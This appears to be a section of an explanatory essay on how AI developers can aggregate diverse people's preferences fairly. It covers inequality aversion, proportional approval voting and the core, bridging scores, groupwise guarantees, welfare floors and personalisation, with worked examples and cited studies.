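Adding up the square root of everyone's utility has this effect, as does any other curve that flattens as utility rises. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, examine what a designer gains by also giving some people extra weight. In their setting, language models guess how each person would choose between pairs of answers, and the developer can afford to replace only some of the guesses with the person's real choices. A person's utility $U_i$ is a measure of how accurately the training data represent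 that person's preferences. The developer decides which questions to ask by maximising

$$\sum_i w_i \, \frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

where $w_i$ is the person's weight and $\varepsilon$ is a positive constant. At $\rho = 1$ with equal weights, this amounts to maximising the average. Lower values of $\rho$ give more priority to people whom the data represent badly.

Asking person $i$ a question adds roughly the expected improvement in $U_i$ times $w_i (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$. The weight $w_i$ stays fixed, but the other factor shrinks as $U_i$ rises. With $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the values Ding and colleagues used, an improvement for someone at 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.90.

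They tested this on simulated people from four regions, with a budget for a fifth of the comparisons, and gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the people. Without inequality aversion, the double weight raised this group's average utility by 9 to 10 percentage points, and more than a third of the budget went to the group. Average utility fell both overall and for the worst-represented tenth of people. Strong inequality aversion then restored 1.2 to 1.5 points to the worst-represented tenth, but lowered the favoured group's utility somewhat. Since the favoured people were initially no worse off than others, their extra weight took help away from people who needed it more.

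Fixed weights are more useful when a group has a claim to some minimum. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the plain average can leave a group below a minimum that the budget could have met. If the groups' minimums can all be met at once, some set of group weights makes it possible to meet them. But if one allocation is uniquely best for the worst-represented person, a strong enough aversion to inequality leads to that allocation whatever the weights.

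The main difficulty is estimating each person's utility. If the developer had known everyone's answers in advance, the same budget could have raised the worst-represented tenth to between 93 and 95 percent, instead of 87 or 88. In two regions, the researchers trained models under four combinations of weights and inequality aversion. The choice of objective hardly mattered after training, since the models differed by at most 0.13 points in how well they predicted people's preferences.

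Random error makes the worst-off person especially hard to identify. Suppose 1,000 people would each approve of 70 percent of an AI's answers, and each rates 20 of them. At least one person will probably, by chance, approve of 35 percent or fewer of the answers they rate. A rule that helps only the worst-off person would then favor someone who is no worse off than the rest. Averaging over the lowest tenth reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

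Utilities also have to be comparable, and RLHF comparisons don't record how much people have at stake. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) illustrate how misleading this can be with an example in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. For 17 percent of people, answer A is worth 1 and answer B is worth nothing. For the other 83 percent, B is worth 0.1 and A is worth nothing. People with a lot at stake choose their favourite 98 percent of the time, while people with little at stake do so only 60 percent of the time. If each person makes one comparison, the choices split evenly between A and B, although A's average utility is twice as high.

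Inequality aversion therefore protects badly off people, whatever group they belong to, if the developer has enough reliable data about each of them. It protects people least when they answer few questions or when their complaint is about something the developer didn't measure.

### Shares for any group that agrees

Other voting rules protect people who agree with one another, whether or not they have anything else in common. Suppose 1,000 people approve or reject proposed rules for an AI, and the developer will adopt ten. Any 100 people who agree are a tenth of the population, so they have a claim to one of the ten places. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) turns this into a condition for choosing $k$ options when there are $n$ voters. If at least $n/k$ people all approve the same option, the final selection must include something that at least one of them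 approves.

*Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (2021) describes a simple procedure that meets the condition. The developer finds the largest group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve some option but have no approved option in the selection yet, adds that option, and repeats until no such group remains. Each step gives at least $n/k$ more people an option they approve, so the developer selects at most $k$ options.

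A stronger version, extended justified representation, accounts for larger groups. If $\ell \cdot n/k$ people agree on at least $\ell$ options, at least one of them must approve at least $\ell$ of the options selected. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (2023) notes that such a selection always exists and that a computer can find one efficiently.

Suppose again that groups A, B and C have 800, 150 and 50 members, and that each group approves only its own list of rules. Adopting the ten most popular rules would give A all ten. Extended justified representation guarantees A eight and B one, and leaves one place open. C is guaranteed none, because it has only 50 of the 100 members needed to claim a place. If the developer adopts 20 rules instead, 50 people are enough to claim a place, and the groups get 16, 3 and 1.

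Proportional Approval Voting, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, requires no information about who belongs to A, B or C. It counts the first adopted rule a person approves as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, then picks the set of rules with the highest total across everyone. With ten places to fill, A gets nine rules, B gets one and C gets none, because B's first rule adds 150 points, A's ninth adds 800/9, or about 89, and C's first adds 50. The same diminishing weights apply to every person, so this is a form of inequality aversion between individuals, measured by how many of the adopted rules each person approves.

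*Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) points out a weakness in these guarantees, which count a group as represented as soon as one of its members is. If a hundred people want the AI to describe charts in words, and one of them also likes an adopted rule about privacy, justified representation is satisfied even if the other 99 get nothing.

The core is a more demanding condition. A selection is in the core if no coalition could take its proportional share of the places and fill them with options that every member would prefer. Formally, for every coalition $V$ and every set of options $S$ with $|S| \le k|V|/n$, some member of $V$ must approve at least as many options in the selection as in $S$.

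The core also protects people who don't all agree on any single option. Suppose there are three camps of 100 people, and each camp likes only one of the ten adopted rules, a different one for each camp. The first camp also likes rejected rules $x$ and $y$, the second likes $y$ and $z$, and the third likes $x$ and $z$. Extended justified representation allows this outcome. The core rules it out because the 300 people have a claim to three places, and using them for $x$, $y$ and $z$ would give each person two rules they like instead of one.

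For years nobody knew whether the core could ever be empty. Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that it is never empty when there are up to eight places to fill. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved the same for any number of places in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, and gave an efficient algorithm for finding a selection in the core. A developer adopting 75 clauses for an AI's constitution can therefore always satisfy every coalition in this sense.

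Proportional selection would include a rule that matters only to B, even if the other 850 people disliked it. The Polis and Remesh scores would rank that rule low because they favour rules that every group accepts. Proportional selection would therefore help small groups, but a proportionally fair list may contain rules that contradict each other. A large group could also still use its places to adopt rules that harm a small one.

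### Proportional answers and rankings

When an AI has to give one answer at a time, it can vary the answer in proportion to people's preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* treats people with the same favourite answer as a group and sets four requirements. Raising an answer in people's rankings must never make the AI give it less often. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the AI must favour the preferred one. The share of the time that the AI gives each group's favourite must be at least some fraction of the group's share of the population. The amount a group can gain by misreporting its preferences must be limited.

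Drawing a person at random and giving their favourite answer would meet all four requirements, but comparisons don't reveal exactly how many people have each answer as their favourite. They do set an upper limit on that number. If 60 percent of people prefer $a$ to $b$, then at most 40 percent can have $b$ as their favourite. The method finds the lowest such limit for each answer, then gives each answer with probability proportional to its limit.

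Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers $a, b, c$, another 30 percent rank them $b, c, a$, and 10 percent rank them $c, b, a$:

| Answer | People whose favourite it is | Upper limit from comparisons | How often the AI gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| $b$ | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| $c$ | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary RLHF beat a random choice of film 78 percent of the time, but some groups' favourites never appeared. The proportional method beat a random choice only 60 percent of the time, but every film appeared at least 49 percent as often as its share of supporters would justify. In a test of how a small language model styled its answers, with preferences simulated by GPT-4.1, this minimum rose from 38 percent under a standard training method to 50 percent under the proportional method.

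The general guarantees are weaker. No method that relies only on comparisons can guarantee a group more than $2/M$ of its share when there are $M$ possible answers, or a tenth of its share when there are 20. The limit on manipulation is also loose, since in the worst case a group with 10 percent of the population could get its favourite answer 55 percent of the time. Proportional answers may also do little to help a small group. If 5 percent of people want an AI to describe their religion respectfully and everyone else prefers mockery, the AI would be respectful in one conversation out of twenty.

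*The End Justifies the Mean* studies how to make rankings proportional, such as the order in which patients should be considered for a kidney. Each person's priorities are represented as a set of weights on features like age and waiting time. If 60 percent of people have weights exactly opposite to those of the other 40 percent, the ordinary average of the weights produces the majority's ranking, and the minority disagrees with the order of every pair of patients.

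The paper proposes the angular mean, the arrow that minimises the average squared angle to everyone's arrows. In this example it lies 72 degrees from the majority's arrow and 108 degrees from the minority's. If the cases are spread evenly in all directions, two arrows at an angle of $\theta$ degrees agree on a share $1 - \theta/180$ of pairs. The majority therefore agrees with the ranking on 60 percent of pairs and the minority on 40 percent. The paper proves that, under this assumption, people with the same priorities always agree with the angular mean's ranking on at least their population share of pairs over time. No fixed set of weights can guarantee this within every batch of cases, but the shortfall shrinks as batches get larger.

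This is a low standard for a small group because two unrelated rankings agree on about half of all pairs. A ranking that ignored a group of 5 percent entirely would usually still give it ten times its share. In a kidney allocation dataset with 404 voters, the person who agreed least with the angular mean got 135 times their proportional share of 1/404, which means they agreed with only about a third of the ranking.

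On the original data, every method performed about equally well because people's priorities were similar. The researchers then kept only the two features that produced the most disagreement. In the kidney data, the ordinary average left someone with 0.3 times their share, while the angular mean gave everyone at least 3.3 times theirs. But each person's share was only 1/404 of the pairs, so 3.3 times that is still less than 1 percent. The guarantee helps a united group of 40 percent much more than it helps someone whose priorities are unique.

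### Bridging more than one division

Scores that reward agreement across a divide can also work without fixed groups. Blair and colleagues object that a single division of the participants, like the one Polis draws, can miss other important ones. They instead use every statement to divide participants into those who approve it and those who don't. A statement's score is the average of how well it bridges each of these divisions. They prove that only averages of this kind satisfy three conditions, including anonymity.

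They offer two ways to measure how well a statement bridges a division. Let $w$ be the share of participants on one side, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the statement's approval rates on the two sides. The first measure, pairwise disagreement, is

$$4 \, w(1-w) \, a_1 a_2$$

Averaged over all divisions, the first measure is, apart from a constant, a sum over every pair of people who approve the statement. Each pair adds the fraction of all statements on which the two voted differently, so a statement scores well if many people who disagree about other things approve it. The second measure, the $p$-mean, combines the two approval rates with the formula that Bakker and colleagues used for individuals' scores, but weights each side by its size. At $p = 1$ it is the overall approval rate, and as $p$ falls without limit it approaches the lower of the two rates.

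The measures treat small minorities very differently. If 60 percent of each side approve a statement, pairwise disagreement gives 0.36 when the sides are equal in size and 0.07 when they are split 95 to 5. The lower of the two sides' approval rates is 0.60 in both cases, so using that rate protects a small minority better on a question that sets it apart. But if only one of 50 statements separates the minority from everyone else, that division contributes 2 percent of the average.

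The number of statements about a topic affects how much protection people get, and someone could exploit this by submitting many similar ones. Blair and colleagues suggest giving more weight to statements that moderators or a language model judge to be substantial. This would give the organisers back some control over how people are divided.

The tests used approval votes from an experiment during the 2007 French presidential election, with 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. Both new scores ranked the centrist François Bayrou first, and 47 percent of the voters approved of him. The Polis score ranked him eleventh because of how its clustering happened to divide the voters.

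The new scores were also less affected by missing votes. Participants in a typical Polis consultation vote on only about 15 percent of the statements. When Blair and colleagues hid votes in a way that imitated Polis, the Polis ranking at low voting rates was negatively correlated with the ranking from complete data, while the new rankings stayed stable. These are good reasons to prefer the new scores, but the tests didn't measure whether any minority fared better. A bridging score also can't protect something that only a minority wants, because a high score requires support from both sides.

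### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth try to serve many overlapping groups at once with an AI that can give different people different answers. Training a separate model for each group wouldn't work, because a person in several groups can get only one answer. Training one for every combination of 20 groups could require more than a million models.

The method keeps one set of answer probabilities for each group. When a user asks something, the AI mixes the probabilities for all the groups the user belongs to. After each comparison during training, the method updates the probabilities for every group that includes the person who made the comparison.

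The guarantee concerns distortion, the average utility that the best fixed mix of answers would give a group, divided by the average utility the group actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under the best fixed mix, and 2 means it gets half as much. With enough data, the upper limit on distortion for every listed group approaches

$$\frac{c}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{c}+1}{e^{c}-1}$$

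where $c$ measures how reliably people choose the answer with the higher utility. At $c = 1$ the limit is 1.08, and at $c = 4$ it is 2.07. Reliable choices make the limit worse because they reveal less about the strength of people's preferences. If someone always picks the better answer, the developer can't tell a small improvement from a large one. The limit is much better for groups whose members share a favourite answer.

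In an experiment with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues listed six overlapping groups, including one of everybody. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a standard method that serves everyone the same mix. Serving coffees completely at random gave 1.12, so the standard method, trained on the whole population, left some group worse off than chance would.

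This guarantee requires the developer to list the groups beforehand and know who belongs to them, both in training and whenever someone uses the AI. The amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest one. If the smallest group makes up 1 percent of the population, the developer needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as if it made up 10 percent. Other researchers have sought methods that make accurate predictions for a huge number of overlapping subgroups at once, but these too can protect only subgroups that the recorded data can describe.

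### Floors that the aggregate can't override

Wojtowicz and colleagues' floor for individual welfare also applies to the original example with groups A, B and C. Suppose each person's utility equals their group's average, the AI can follow policy X in some conversations and Y in others, and nobody's expected utility may fall below 0.5. Members of C get 0.3 under X and 0.6 under Y, so the AI can follow X in at most a third of conversations. The best mix gives an average utility of 0.65, compared with 0.715 for X alone.

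Here too the floor gives C's members extra weight, and the amount depends on how badly X serves them. The mix maximizes a weighted sum in which A has a weight of 0.60, B has 0.11 and C has 0.29. A member of C then has about 8 times the weight of a member of A, compared with 16 times under equal group votes. If someone finds a policy that A likes as much as X and that gives everyone at least 0.5, the extra weight disappears.

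A floor for individuals requires no list of groups but does require an estimate of each person's utility, so some designers set floors for groups instead. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami that maximises the population's welfare while guaranteeing minimum levels to specified groups. The method uses separate feedback from each group. Floors can also conflict. In the example, a floor of 0.65 is impossible because neither policy gives a member of C more than 0.6.

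Rights prohibit particular conduct, such as helping someone harass a person because of their religion, without requiring anyone to measure utility. They protect a group of any size, and its members don't have to win a vote each time. But someone has to anticipate the harm and write the rule, which is hardest when the people affected have problems that are rare or unfamiliar to the developer.

### Different answers for different people

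Personalised models learn what each user wants, which goes further than letting users choose their own settings. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a model trained on average preferences suits an average user who may not exist. Someone with unusual preferences about formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models, adapting to individual users improved results by 15 to 30 percent.

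Gârbacea proposes limiting personalisation according to who bears its effects. Style, tone and level of detail mainly affect the user, so users should control them. Factual accuracy and the treatment of third parties should be the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between, and she would allow personalisation there only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them.

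That middle category contains many of the hardest questions. For example, people will disagree about whether an answer about a small religion mainly concerns the user or the religion's followers, so the developer still has to aggregate people's views to set the limits. Gârbacea suggests setting them through open deliberation, which would again raise the question of how to count the participants.

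Personalisation can also expose the people it is meant to help. A system can infer someone's health, politics or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences. A member of a persecuted minority may accept worse answers to avoid having a profile that reveals who they are. New users get little benefit until the system has learned something about them. A system that always gives people what they already like may also isolate them from other views.

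### Three hard cases

Three cases from earlier sections show where these methods differ most from group votes. The first is the seven blind people among 100, who are spread across two language groups. The second is South Africa's black majority at the end of apartheid, which was both large and badly off. The third is someone like Azra Zornić, who refuses to declare membership in any ethnic group.

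| Method | Seven blind people in 100 | Poor majority of 77 percent | Person who names no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group votes | Help only if blind people are a listed group | Cut its weight to a quarter when there are four groups | No vote, or a share of "Other" |
| Inequality aversion between persons | Helps if the data show how badly the AI serves them | Helps every badly off member | Helps on the same terms as anyone else |
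| Proportional selection | Guarantees one rule if they agree and there are at least 15 places | Guarantees seven of ten rules if members agree | Counts them with whoever shares their views |
| Bridging over many divisions | Rarely lets them block a rule | Lets a united majority block almost anything | Counts their vote in every division |
| Groupwise guarantees | Apply only if the group is listed and membership is known | Apply if the group is listed | Apply only to the population as a whole |
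| Floors for individuals | Help if the floor covers access to charts | Help up to the floor, and may leave a large gap above it | Help on the same terms as anyone else |
| Personalisation | Solves the problem for their own use | Doesn't affect how an AI treats them when others use it | Works without a label |

Equal group votes do badly in all three cases unless the developer has listed the right groups, and listing the right groups makes matters worse for the poor majority. Equal group votes do best for a small, listed group that wants a large say over an answer everyone shares. None of the alternatives would give C's 50 members a third of the influence over such an answer, but they could protect those members from a very bad one, give them a place on a long list of rules, or let them choose for themselves where the choice affects nobody else.

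Even a floor for individuals may need group labels to work. If a job-screening system underestimates Roma applicants' abilities and the developer relies on its estimates, the records will show no one below the floor. The developer will probably notice the error only by comparing Roma applicants with others.
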